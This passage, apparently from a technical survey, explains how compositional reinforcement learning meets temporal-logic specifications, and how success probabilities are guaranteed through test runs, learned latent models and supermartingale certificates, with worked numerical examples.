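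Now suppose the robot must succeed with probability 0.95 at the lowest possible cost. Among the four plans, only the one that is safe twice is good enough. But the planner can also choose at random. Neary and colleagues' flow constraints, which ICRL uses to set minimum success rates, apply here too. Let s₁, f₁, s₂ and f₂ be the expected number of times that the planner starts the safe or fast policy for each sub-task. It then minimises

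50s₁ + 10f₁ + 50s₂ + 10f₂

subject to

- s₁ + f₁ = 1
- s₂ + f₂ = 0.99s₁ + 0.90f₁
- 0.99s₂ + 0.90f₂ ≥ 0.95
- no count below 0

Unlike in ICRL, the planner already knows the success rates here, so the problem is linear and easy to solve. The best plan uses the safe policy for the first sub-task 66% of the time and the fast one otherwise, and always uses the safe policy for the second. Its cost is about 84.5, 15 less than using the safe policy for both sub-tasks.

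A designer might instead fix equal success rates beforehand, at √0.95 or about 0.975 for each sub-task. Each sub-task then uses its safe policy about 83% of the time, and the total cost is about 85.3. This is only 1% more than the best plan costs, because the two sub-tasks are so similar. If the safe policy for the second sub-task cost 15 instead of 50, the best plan would cost 50.9 and the equal split 57.0. Setting the rates and costs together helps more when the cost of added reliability varies more between sub-tasks.

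If the constraint is replaced by a penalty for failure and a single total is minimised, no penalty singles out the plan with a success rate of 0.95. With a penalty below about 444, the plan with the lowest total is to be fast twice, which has a success rate of 0.81. Between about 444 and 499, it is fast and then safe (0.891), and above 499 it is safe twice (0.980). At the exact switching point of about 499.4, the plan with 0.95 only ties with two others.

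One weakness of the constraint is that it holds only on average. In about a third of runs, the random choice is "fast", and the robot follows a plan that succeeds only 89.1% of the time. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, raise this objection to constrained MDPs, the standard framework for such problems, and add that thresholds can be very hard to set and interpret.

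### Specification first, cost second

Voloshin and colleagues avoid thresholds by ranking the two objectives. Their method picks the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest satisfaction probability. Such an objective is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

They motivate this with a network that must deliver packets safely. On one route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. Only the second route can satisfy the specification. If the designer instead assigns a recurring cost R to the state "received" and S to the state "stolen", the long-run average cost is R for the first route and pS + (1 − p)R for the second. The second average is lower only if R is greater than S, so the designer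 would have to assign a higher cost to delivery than to theft. The example depends on costs that don't take into account who has read the packet. If the state recorded that, ordinary costs could also favour the second route.

For endless tasks, Voloshin and colleagues split the cost into the total J that the agent pays before it settles into its final pattern of behaviour, and the average cost per step g after that. The policy should minimise J + λg, where the designer chooses the weight λ. Their algorithm, LCP, adds costs to the earlier reduction of endless tasks to reachability. It works on the product MDP in three steps:

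1. **Find the end components.** It samples every action in every state, and identifies the sets of states in which the agent can stay forever while visiting an accepting state again and again.
2. **Plan inside them.** For each of these sets, it finds the policy with the lowest average cost per step.
3. **Plan the way there.** It looks for the cheapest route among those most likely to reach one of the sets. Getting stuck elsewhere has a very large but finite cost, which puts success ahead of economy.

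In step 2, the lowest-cost behaviour may never visit the accepting state. In the paper's example, choosing at random among the permitted actions costs 5 per step on average, while alternating between two low-cost states costs 4 but violates the specification. LCP mostly follows the low-cost policy and picks a random permitted action with a tiny probability. The agent then visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, and the designer can bring the average cost as close to 4 as desired.

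This solution satisfies the formula but may not be what anyone wants. If a robot must patrol two rooms forever and earns a reward of 1 for every step at a charger in room A, it loses 10 in reward on each ten-step trip to room B. One trip every 1,000 steps gives an average reward of 0.99, and one trip every million steps gives 0.99999. Both schedules satisfy the specification with probability 1, and making trips rarer always raises the average. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may take exponentially long to complete a single loop. They suggest adding a time limit to the formula, or costs that favour quick returns.

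LCP has a PAC guarantee for both objectives, with a tolerance of ε_φ for the satisfaction probability and ε_V for the cost. The guarantee requires a simulator that can sample any action in any state, a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and positive costs. One term in the required number of samples is proportional to 1/(ε_V²·ε_φ⁴), so halving both tolerances multiplies that term by 64.

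The experiments needed far fewer samples than the theory suggests. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent had to find food and always avoid a ghost. In theory, finding the end components alone would take about 350 samples of each action in each state, but LCP found a good policy after 11. Its satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than that of LCRL, a Q-learning method, even when LCRL received additional rewards for progress. In a second test, a car had to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. LCP again learned the task and plain LCRL failed, but LCRL with the additional rewards did relatively well. The main results are about satisfying the specification, so they give little evidence of how much the second objective reduces costs.

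The costs J and g cover only the runs that satisfy the specification. In the safe-or-fast example, every successful run of either mixed plan costs 60, so the two plans are equal by this measure. The saving of 4.9 comes entirely from runs that fail.

A lexicographic planner would not choose either mixed plan anyway. It would be safe twice, and it would still do so if the safe policy cost 5,000, because no saving can make up for the slightest loss of success. The cost matters only when several policies tie for the highest satisfaction probability. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study a setting where ties are the rule. They make two assumptions:

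- The MDP is communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state.
- The specification is an absolute liveness property, which means that no finite beginning of a run can violate it. An LTL formula φ that some run satisfies has this property if it is equivalent to F φ.

Under these assumptions, the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, since the agent can recover from any mistake. If it is 1, many policies usually achieve it, and the method looks for the one with the highest average reward.

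The agent learns in one uninterrupted lifetime, without restarts. It uses Differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After each step, the agent calculates

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and moves both Q(s, a) and r̄ a little in the direction of δ. This algorithm needs a communicating MDP, and the product of such an MDP with an automaton may not be one. For example, the automaton may have states that the agent can never return to. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct a special reward machine that keeps the product communicating.

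They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but they don't prove how many steps this takes. In their experiments, it reliably found optimal policies without restarts, including where earlier methods failed. When they allowed restarts, it took about as long to train as the other methods.

The assumptions exclude most of the tasks in the previous sections. A robot that falls into lava can't come back, so its MDP is not communicating. A single step can also violate the specification "never touch the obstacle". Adding F changes this specification to "from some point on, never touch the obstacle", which allows any number of collisions before that point. The method suits monitoring or process control, where the system runs indefinitely and can recover from mistakes.

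### Keeping several policies for each sub-task

With a single policy per sub-task, the planner must accept whatever balance between objectives the training produced. The best trade-off may depend on what comes later in the plan, which the sub-task's designer doesn't know. The solution is to keep every policy that could be best in some context. The outcomes of these policies form a Pareto curve, where improving one objective would make another worse.

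*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) uses such curves for buildings made of rooms with several exits, where the objectives are the probabilities of leaving through each exit. In one room, one policy reaches the two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The robot gets stuck in the remaining runs. If the rest of the task succeeds with probability v₁ from the first exit and v₂ from the second, the policies complete the whole task with probabilities 0.2v₁ + 0.4v₂ and 0.3v₁ + 0.1v₂. The second policy is better only if v₁ is more than three times v₂. ICRL would have to choose one exit per subsystem and count the other as a failure.

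Calculating the exact curve can take a lot of computation, so Watanabe and colleagues enclose it between two approximations. The algorithm picks a weight for each exit and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. That policy's exit probabilities give a point on or below the curve, and the algorithm rules out all points with a higher weighted sum. It repeats this with other weights until the gap between the approximations is small enough. It then replaces the room with a small MDP that contains only entrances, exits and a failure state, with one action for each corner of the approximate curve. Joining these small MDPs gives upper and lower bounds for the whole building.

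The bounds are provably correct, even if the robot can go back and forth between rooms, but they can be far apart. In one example without loops, two rooms with bounds 0.1 and 0.05 apart give bounds 0.165 apart for the pair. Loops can widen the gap much more. If a robot leaves a room through the desired exit with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and otherwise returns for another attempt with probability 0.99, its eventual success rate is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so a gap of 0.008 grows to 0.8. Errors can also disappear, because a poor approximation of a room does no harm if the best plan never enters it.

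According to the paper, the method can handle models with billions of states. But it analyses known models, so a learner would first have to estimate the transition probabilities or train a policy for each set of weights.

The same approach works for success and cost. In the safe-or-fast example, the curve for the whole task runs through three plans: fast twice, fast then safe, and safe twice. A planner can use the curve to find the lowest-cost plan for any required success rate, and a rate of 0.95 lies on the segment between the last two plans. The number of plans on the curve can stay small. Ten sub-tasks like these in a row give 1,024 combinations of safe and fast, but only 11 are corners of the curve. In those 11, all the fast policies come before all the safe ones, so most failures happen early, before much cost has built up.

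A point between two corners of the Pareto curve requires a random choice. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) rule out such choices because they care about how a robot behaves in one deployment, not on average over many. Their robot learns a task from demonstrations and represents it as an automaton with probabilities, which also indicate how the demonstrators prefer to do the task. In one example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. The planner treats the surroundings as an opponent and calculates the Pareto curve between the demonstrators' preferences and the robot's costs. Every strategy on this curve completes the task whatever the opponent does. In the experiments, costs and preferences stayed within the predicted bounds. But ruling out randomisation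 leaves fewer trade-offs to choose from. In the safe-or-fast example, it would raise the cost of a 0.95 success rate from 84.5 to 99.5.

### Keeping the where and when

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that planners should do without rewards altogether. Their method describes a sub-task with two functions. In state x under action a, g is the probability of achieving the goal and c the probability of not violating a constraint. The best achievable probability of success κ(x) then satisfies

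κ(x) = max over a of c · [g + (1 − g) · Σ P(x, a, x′) · κ(x′)]

The agent must avoid a violation now and reach the goal either now or later. If several actions are equally good, the agent takes the one with the shortest expected time to success.

The method also calculates a reachability kernel η(x′, t | x), the probability that a policy started in x ends in state x′ after exactly t steps. Success and failure have separate parts, which together add up to 1. To run two policies in a row, the planner adds up all the ways of splitting the time between them:

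η(x″, t | x) = Σ η₂(x″, t − t₁ | x′) · η₁(x′, t₁ | x)

where the sum covers every intermediate state x′ and time t₁. For a constructed example, let the first policy succeed after 10 steps with probability 0.6 or after 20 with probability 0.3, and the second after 5 steps with probability 0.5 or after 30 with probability 0.4. Each has a single exit. The pair then succeeds after 15, 25, 40 or 50 steps, with probabilities 0.30, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.12. If the robot's battery lasts 45 steps, it will finish in time with probability 0.69, although the policies' success rates multiply to 0.81.

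A planner can't answer such questions from a sum of discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the exit, a value of 0.5 could mean an even chance of immediate success or certain success after 69 steps. Ringstrom and Schrater point out that a planner with a kernel can calculate the discounted value of any reward r at the exit as Σ η(x′, t | x)·γᵗ·r(x′), but can't recover the kernel from that value. To find out when and where a reward-maximising policy succeeds, it would have to analyse the policy's behaviour again. They also know of no way to split a large problem with sparse rewards into local value functions that add up to the correct total.

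Durations let the planner predict other quantities. In the paper's main example, a honey badger in a grid must fetch a key, honey and flowers and bring the honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain pass, without dying of thirst. The planner calculates a kernel for movement alone and uses the duration of each leg to predict how thirsty the badger will be, so it doesn't have to plan over all combinations of position, thirst and possessions. The plan it finds succeeds with probability 0.3, and the kernels show where and when the failures that make up the other 0.7 occur, for instance in a fire.

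This separation works only if thirst develops in the same way whichever route the badger takes within a region. A battery that drains faster uphill would violate this assumption, unless the designer treated the slopes as separate regions. Two routes that reach the same exit at the same time have identical kernels, even if one uses twice as much energy. Their option models can differ, because R includes the cost of every step.

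Leaving out rewards also doesn't avoid the question of how much success is worth. Ringstrom and Schrater's method is lexicographic, maximising κ first and using time only to break ties. It would choose a plan that takes a year over one that takes a minute if the slow plan were even slightly more likely to succeed. They acknowledge that the method can produce overly cautious policies.

Rewards also give credit for partial success. Suppose a robot has to deliver five parcels and each delivery works 90% of the time, independently of the others. It delivers 4.5 parcels on average but all five only 59% of the time. Under the specification "deliver all five", the run fails as soon as the robot drops one parcel. Every way of continuing then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so the robot has no reason to deliver the rest unless it gets a reward for each parcel.

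Much of the disagreement is about the standard practice of combining everything into one discounted number, which a planner doesn't have to do. With γ = 1, the P of an option model consists of true exit probabilities, and R can still hold the energy used, provided the option is certain to stop. P and R compose by the same rule as before. Ringstrom's own earlier work combined kernels with costs. In *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020), the planner uses operators that jump from the start of a sub-task policy to its end, and its objective can include the cost of following each policy. The theory assumes that actions have predictable results.

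Ringstrom and Schrater support their position with mathematics and small grid worlds, but don't test their method against a reward-based planner. Their search over sequences of sub-tasks can take exponential time and produces a fixed sequence. They leave plans for random environments, which would react to how each sub-task turns out, to future work. Kernels also need more memory than option models. For a sub-task with 1,000 starting states, four exits and up to 200 possible durations, a kernel has 800,000 entries. An option model has 5,000, including the expected rewards, but it can't predict whether the robot will arrive before its battery runs out.

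## What can be verified, and how strongly

A statement such as "this robot succeeds with probability 0.95" can rest on very different evidence. It may come from counting successful test runs, from a calculation in a model learned from data, or from a proof that uses the exact transition probabilities.

| Evidence | What it assumes | What it establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Independent runs that start the way later ones will | A lower bound on the average success rate, at a chosen confidence | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
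| PAC guarantee on a learned model | A simulator, and training that covers the states the robot will enter | A limit on the gap between model and simulator, at a chosen confidence | Often millions of observed transitions |
| Certificate | Known transition probabilities | A lower bound from every entry state, with no sampling error | A number of checks that grows exponentially with the dimension of the state |

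### What a faultless test record shows

A policy with true success rate p succeeds in all n test runs with probability pⁿ. If all n runs succeed, a tester can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that p is at least δ^(1/n), because any lower rate would produce n successes with probability below δ.

Neary and colleagues tested each subsystem in the labyrinth with 300 runs, and their final plan uses five subsystems. Suppose all 1,500 runs had succeeded, the best possible case. For lower bounds on all five success rates to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester can allow each bound a 1% risk of error (the Bonferroni correction). Each bound is then 0.01^(1/300), or about 0.985, and their product is about 0.926, below the required 0.95. Reaching 0.95 would take 449 runs per subsystem without a failure, or 2,245 in total.

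A few failures lower the bound considerably. A subsystem that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured success rate of 0.99, the minimum that the planner set for the detour. But the lower bound at 99% confidence is about 0.967, and five such subsystems together guarantee a success rate of only about 0.85.

Testing the whole system takes far fewer runs. Since 0.05^(1/59) is just above 0.95, 59 faultless runs from start to finish are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system succeeds at least 95% of the time. They contain 295 sub-task runs, and each sub-task after the first automatically starts in the states where the previous policy actually ends.

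The results of the 2,245 separate runs can be reused in other plans, whereas the 59 complete runs apply to one plan for one task. The separate tests give each subsystem its own lower bound of about 0.990, which a planner can use in other combinations. For example, a plan with three of the subsystems has a bound of about 0.970 without any new tests. If five tasks each use all five subsystems in a different order, testing every complete plan takes 90 faultless runs per task, again with 95% confidence in all the results together. That is 2,250 sub-task runs, almost the same number as in the separate tests. With more than five tasks, the separate tests require fewer runs.

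For a single plan, a tester can get a stronger guarantee from the same records by bounding the product of the five success rates directly. If that product were below 0.95, the chance that 59 runs of every subsystem all succeeded would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. So 59 faultless runs per subsystem certify a product of at least 0.95 for that one combination, and 300 certify at least 0.990, compared with 0.926 from separate bounds. Splitting the task therefore doesn't itself require many more runs, but requiring a bound for each subsystem does, since 59 runs each give individual bounds of only about 0.925.

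### Averages and minimums

The composition theorem requires a success rate that holds from every entry state, but ICRL's test runs start from randomly drawn entry states. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that such runs give "only rough estimates" of the minimum success rate, particularly for the rolling ball, whose entry regions contain infinitely many states.

Suppose a policy succeeds everywhere except in a trap that covers 1% of its entry region. Its average success rate over starting points is 0.99, but its minimum is 0. The chance that 300 runs from random starting points all miss the trap is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the trap covers 0.1% of the region, the chance is 74%.

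A small trap can still make the whole plan fail. If the previous policy always follows the same wall and ends its sub-task in the trap, the plan never succeeds, even though both policies passed their tests. More runs from random starting points would measure the average success rate more precisely, but the plan depends on the success rate from the states where the previous policy ends.

If there are finitely many entry states, a tester can test each one. If the five subsystems had 20 entry states each, certifying a minimum success rate of 0.95 for the whole plan would take 741 faultless runs from every state, or 74,100 in total. If the entry states form a continuous region, certifying such a minimum is impossible without a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the success rate can change between neighbouring states.

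DiRL avoids the problem by measuring success where the robot actually arrives, but it does this for only one path. Neary and colleagues' predictions closely matched the measured success of their complete system, which suggests that their labyrinths had no important hidden traps. However, this evidence comes from the complete runs, not from the theorem.

### Intervals, thresholds and fresh runs

Few policies have a faultless record, so a tester usually needs an interval around a measured rate. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use such intervals for several agents that act in the same environment. Each agent has its own temporal formula and a required satisfaction probability. After training, they fix all the policies, carry out n new runs and calculate the share p̂ that satisfies each formula.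 With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability lies within

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which can be applied without knowing the transition probabilities. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the interval extends 0.043 to either side. The policies pass if the interval's lower end is at or above the required probability, and fail if its upper end is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. To test m formulas, the tester uses δ/m for each and can use the same runs for all of them.

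Adalat and colleagues report results for one selected agent from each of eight games. In a coin-collecting game, the required probability was 0.4 and the measured rate was 0.503, with an interval from 0.460 to 0.546, so the agent passed. In a harvesting game, the required probability was 0.8 and the measured rate was 0.817, but the result is inconclusive because the interval, from 0.774 to 0.860, includes values below 0.8. At that measured rate, a clear pass would take about 6,400 runs.

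The other six agents passed comfortably. But the published interval endpoints are averages over five training runs, each of which produced different policies, so they describe a typical outcome and do not certify any one set of policies.

The method works equally well for a single agent with several sub-tasks, but it needs far more runs than necessary when success rates are close to 1. For the five subsystems with 300 faultless runs each, it gives a lower bound of 0.906 per subsystem and about 0.61 for the plan. Certifying 0.95 for the plan would take 25,432 faultless runs per subsystem, compared with 449 using the exact calculation for faultless records. Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the success rate, whereas the exact calculation takes into account that measured rates vary much less between samples when the true rate is near 1.

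The runs must also be new. ICRL tests a subsystem after every round of training and stops once the measurements are good enough, so a lucky measurement can end training too early. Suppose a policy needs a success rate of 0.99 but has a true rate of 0.98 that no longer improves. It has about a 15% chance of reaching 0.99 in a test of 300 runs, and about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests. A separate set of test runs after the last round would remove this bias.

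With several agents, the certificate also stops holding when one of them changes its policy. Adalat and colleagues checked how likely this was by retraining each agent while the others stayed fixed. In the harvesting game, the agents' gains in satisfaction probability added up to about 0.21, so at least one agent had a reason to change. The small gains in the other games are weaker evidence that the agents there had little reason to change, since longer retraining might have found larger gains.

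### Guarantees from a small learned model

Test runs measure a policy only under the tested conditions. A planner could use a model of the environment to calculate what happens under other conditions, but the true model may be unknown or far too large. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) therefore train each policy together with a small model that allows exact calculation. A later version of the work, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, adds further proofs and a second experiment.

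Both versions assume a building with a known map of which rooms have doors between them. What happens inside a room is unknown, and the agent can explore it only in a simulator. Adversaries move around and between the rooms. The agent has to reach a target room, and each sub-task is to leave a room in a given direction without being caught.

The small model, called a latent model, is an MDP with finitely many states. A function φ assigns each state s of the room to a latent state φ(s), and the policy chooses its action from φ(s) alone. The same policy can therefore run in both the room and the model. Training repeats three steps:

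1. **Explore.** The agent acts in the simulator, usually choosing the action it currently considers best and sometimes a random one, and stores what happens.
2. **Improve the model.** The algorithm adjusts φ and the latent transition probabilities to match the stored transitions.
3. **Improve the policy.** It applies deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, to the latent states.

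Earlier methods trained a large policy first and then compressed it into a smaller one. Here, the agent learns the small policy directly.

### How far the model can be wrong

The guarantee depends on the transition loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next latent state:

L = average of D( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) )

Here φP is the true distribution of the next latent state, P̄ is the model's prediction, and D is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. D is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The average is taken over the states and actions that occur in the long run under the policy.

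The true distribution is unknown, so the algorithm estimates L from observed transitions. It averages the probabilities that the model gave to each observed next state and subtracts the result from 1. With 14,979 transitions, L is less than this estimate plus 0.01 with 95% confidence.

If V is the policy's discounted value in the room and V̄ its value in the model, then

average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

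This PAC guarantee concerns discounted values because no PAC guarantee is possible for undiscounted reachability without further assumptions. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99 times L. The best published estimate of L for any of the policies is 0.32, which gives a bound of about 32. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the guarantee provides no information about these policies.

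L would have to be about 0.0005 to limit the average gap to 0.05, and estimating that limit to within 0.05 would take about 5.9 million transitions. For the states where runs begin, the limit is L multiplied by the average run length and divided by 1 − γ. If runs average 100 steps, L would have to be about 0.000005 to keep this second limit at 0.05.

Part of the problem is that the estimate can exceed the true loss. Suppose an action leads to one of two latent states with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that. The true loss is 0, but the model gives each observed outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. In a building with randomly moving adversaries, the estimate can stay high even for a perfect model. The published estimates, which range from 0.32 to 0.78, therefore don't prove that the models are bad. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify,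 and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) also describes current estimates of this kind of error as conservative.

### From rooms to a planner

A policy that leaves a room by the right-hand door may be safe if the robot entered from below but unsafe if it entered from the left, so the planner needs to know more than which room the robot is in. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the entry door is enough. Each state of the high-level model is therefore a door and the direction in which the robot passed through it. A three-by-three building with doors between all neighbouring rooms has 12 doors, so its model has 24 such states plus one for failure, however complicated the rooms are.

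The probability of moving from one door to the next in this model is the policy's discounted value. If the robot crosses one room in i steps and the next in j, the discounts multiply to γ^(i+j), which is the discount for the complete run. Standard algorithms then find the planner with the highest discounted value.

Each policy learned in its own training room, where the robot's starting states may be distributed differently from those the planner produces. A model could therefore be accurate in training but poor in the part of the room the robot later uses. Delgrange and colleagues show that the room guarantees still carry over if training covers all the states the robot will visit, but the loss must be multiplied by a constant. If training and use involve the same starting states, the constant is at most the largest ratio between their probabilities, raised to the power of the number of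 states. With 100 states, one of which occurs twice as often in use as in training, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. The later paper proves only that some constant exists.

The experiments are more informative than the bounds. In the table below, the success rate is the share of runs that reached the target, and the other two columns contain discounted values for γ = 0.99.

| Environment | Success rate | Value predicted by the model | Value observed |
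|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions are close to the observed values in the video game Doom, where the agent sees camera images, but far too high in the grid. The model predicts a discounted value, so the fair comparison is with the last column, where the grid prediction for nine rooms and three lives is 43 times too high. That prediction, 0.434, requires at least some runs to succeed within 83 steps, whereas the observed figures imply that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal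 Guarantees* nevertheless calls the grid predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the success rate and the observed value.

Discounting makes even an accurate prediction lower than the success rate. The Doom prediction of 0.242 is therefore a lower bound if the model is right, but it is of little use to someone who needs to know whether the true rate is 0.5 or 0.9.

The method produced good controllers. It used the same four policies, one for each direction, in every room of the grid, and the planner combined them without retraining as the number of rooms and adversaries grew. A single deep Q-learning agent struggled to learn the nine-room task, even with extra rewards for getting closer to the target. But reusing the policies has limits, since the success rate with 49 rooms was only 2.7%.

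### Certificates for known dynamics

If the transition probabilities are known, a proof can replace both the test runs and the learned model. Žikelić and colleagues, whose work the section on required success rates mentioned, use certificates called reach-avoid supermartingales. Such a certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, which one can think of as a level of danger. To prove that a fixed policy succeeds with probability at least p, V must meet four conditions:

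- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every entry state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every forbidden state.
- Outside the exit region, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

The proof has two parts. Since V doesn't rise on average, a run that starts with V at most 1 reaches the level 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. This limits the chance of entering a forbidden state. V also can't keep falling by ε on average forever, because it is never negative. So with probability 1, the run either enters the exit region or reaches the level 1/(1 − p), which means it succeeds with probability at least p.

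As an invented example, suppose a robot on a narrow path has its exit at position 0 and a cliff at position 5. It starts at position 2. Each step takes it one position towards the exit with probability 0.8 and one position towards the cliff with probability 0.2. One possible certificate triples with every position:

| Position | 0 (exit) | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 (cliff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
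| V | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

From position 2, the expected value after one step is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 3, or about 0.87, down from 1. It falls by the same proportion from positions 1, 3 and 4. The chance of reaching the cliff is therefore at most 1/27, and the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.963. The exact probability is 0.985, so the certificate is correct but its bound is somewhat low.

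A certificate may be hard to find, but checking it requires only the four conditions, however it was found. A neural network can therefore learn V, as long as a separate program then checks the conditions. The transition probabilities must be known to compute the expected value in the last condition.

In a continuous space, the program can't check every state, so it usually checks a grid of points and requires the conditions to hold at each one by a margin. If the policy, the dynamics and V all change gradually enough, the conditions must also hold between the points. If the check fails, the learner trains again with the failing states as new examples.

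### Combining certificates over the graph

A certificate works for sub-tasks because V is at most 1 throughout the entry region. The bound therefore holds from every entry state, which the composition theorem requires and test runs can't establish. Any trap in the entry region, however small, would make a valid V impossible.

Žikelić and colleagues apply this to the abstract graph of a SpectRL formula. Each edge gets a policy and a certificate that covers its whole starting region, and the bounds along a path multiply. The planner can then look for a path whose product meets the required probability. If five sub-tasks in a row each had the path and cliff from the example, the certificates would guarantee 0.963⁵, or about 0.83, although the true success rate would be about 0.93. Because slightly pessimistic bounds become very pessimistic over many sub-tasks, they derive a tighter bound. Their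 experiments use a version of the nine-room task with random disturbances.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* points out two restrictions of this method compared with latent models. It needs known transition probabilities, whereas a latent model needs only a simulator, and its policies must choose one fixed action in each state. Delgrange and colleagues add that the method's obstacles stand still, while their own adversaries move between rooms.

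The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for a robot with two coordinates and 100 million for the rolling ball, whose state is its position and velocity in two dimensions. For the simulated robot arm in the DiRL experiments, whose state has 25 numbers, the grid would have 10⁵⁰ points. A program can use a coarser grid where V changes slowly, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Delgrange's overview describes the same limits for learned certificates in general. They need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, or fully known and differentiable dynamics, or they fail to scale to large environments.

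### Proofs for neural controllers

Where randomness plays little role, a proof can follow sets of states instead of expected values. Jothimurugan's dissertation does this for a small racing car whose neural controllers must drive it through tracks made of the five kinds of segment described earlier. For each kind, the proof needs an entry region and an exit region. A verification program then computes a set containing every position, heading and speed the car could have after each step. The proof for a segment succeeds if these sets never touch a wall and the last one lies inside the exit region.

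The exit region of each segment must also fit inside the entry region of every segment that may follow. Five kinds of segment therefore require five proofs about driving and 25 comparisons of regions. Together these cover tracks of any length, because the car always leaves a segment in a state that the next segment's proof covers. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible tracks with 25 segments, too many to test one by one.

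Splitting the track also makes each proof easier. An enclosure has to contain every state the car could reach, so it usually also contains some that the car can't reach, and these accumulate from step to step. Over a long track, the enclosure could grow until it touched a wall even if the car never would. With separate segments, each proof starts from a region of fixed size.

The car suits this method because a few numbers describe its motion. Its controller takes laser distances as input, which the program can calculate from the car's position and the known shape of the walls. If the controller used camera images instead, the program would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce, including the effects of changing light and dirt on the lens. The latent model for Doom doesn't need this description, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

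### Whether the formula is the right one

Test runs, latent models and certificates all concern the probability that a run satisfies a given formula. They don't show whether the formula captures the intended task. In the harvesting game, the formula requires that the agent collect at least one apple and that other players never hit it with their beam. An agent that picks one apple and then stands in a corner satisfies the formula, though most people would probably not call that harvesting. Thousands more test runs would narrow the interval around 0.817 but would not reveal this mismatch.

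Automatic checks of formulas, such as those with Z3, have the same limitation. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes both a specification and a program that models a new environment, and a verifier reports contradictions between them. If a delivery robot found a corridor blocked, the language model would revise the specification and the program, and the verifier would check them again. This could catch many mistakes. But if the language model takes "deliver the parcel" to mean "reach the door" and writes both the specification and the program that way, the verifier will find no contradiction. The revised specification may also omit something that mattered to the person who wrote the original.

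The missing information has to come from people, for instance from someone who watches runs that satisfy the formula and judges whether they are acceptable. As with test runs, if 59 randomly chosen runs are all acceptable, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs are. But a sample this small will usually miss rare problems. If one run in 1,000 is unacceptable, there is a 94% chance that none of the 59 shows the problem.

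### Whether the simulator matches the world

Most of these guarantees also apply to a simulator or a set of equations. The wheeled robot in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* completed its new route in all five runs of a detailed simulation and then failed on real gravel. Five successes in five runs establish only that the success rate in simulation is at least 0.55, with 95% confidence. Even five thousand successful runs would probably not have predicted the failure, because the simulation didn't reproduce how the robot turned on loose ground.

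Small errors in a simulator can add up over a long task. If the real and simulated distributions of the next state differ by at most η at every step, measured the same way as the transition loss, then the success probabilities over H steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ. For a task of 500 steps, η must be about 0.0001 or less to keep this bound below 0.05. Checking this would require real transitions from everywhere the robot might go. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because no forklift passed while the robot was collecting data.

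Tests on the physical robot don't depend on the simulator. Fifty-nine runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 0.95, as long as the ground, the weather and the robot's condition stay the same as in the tests. If one run fails, the tester needs 93 runs in total to support the same conclusion, and the failed run may have damaged the robot.
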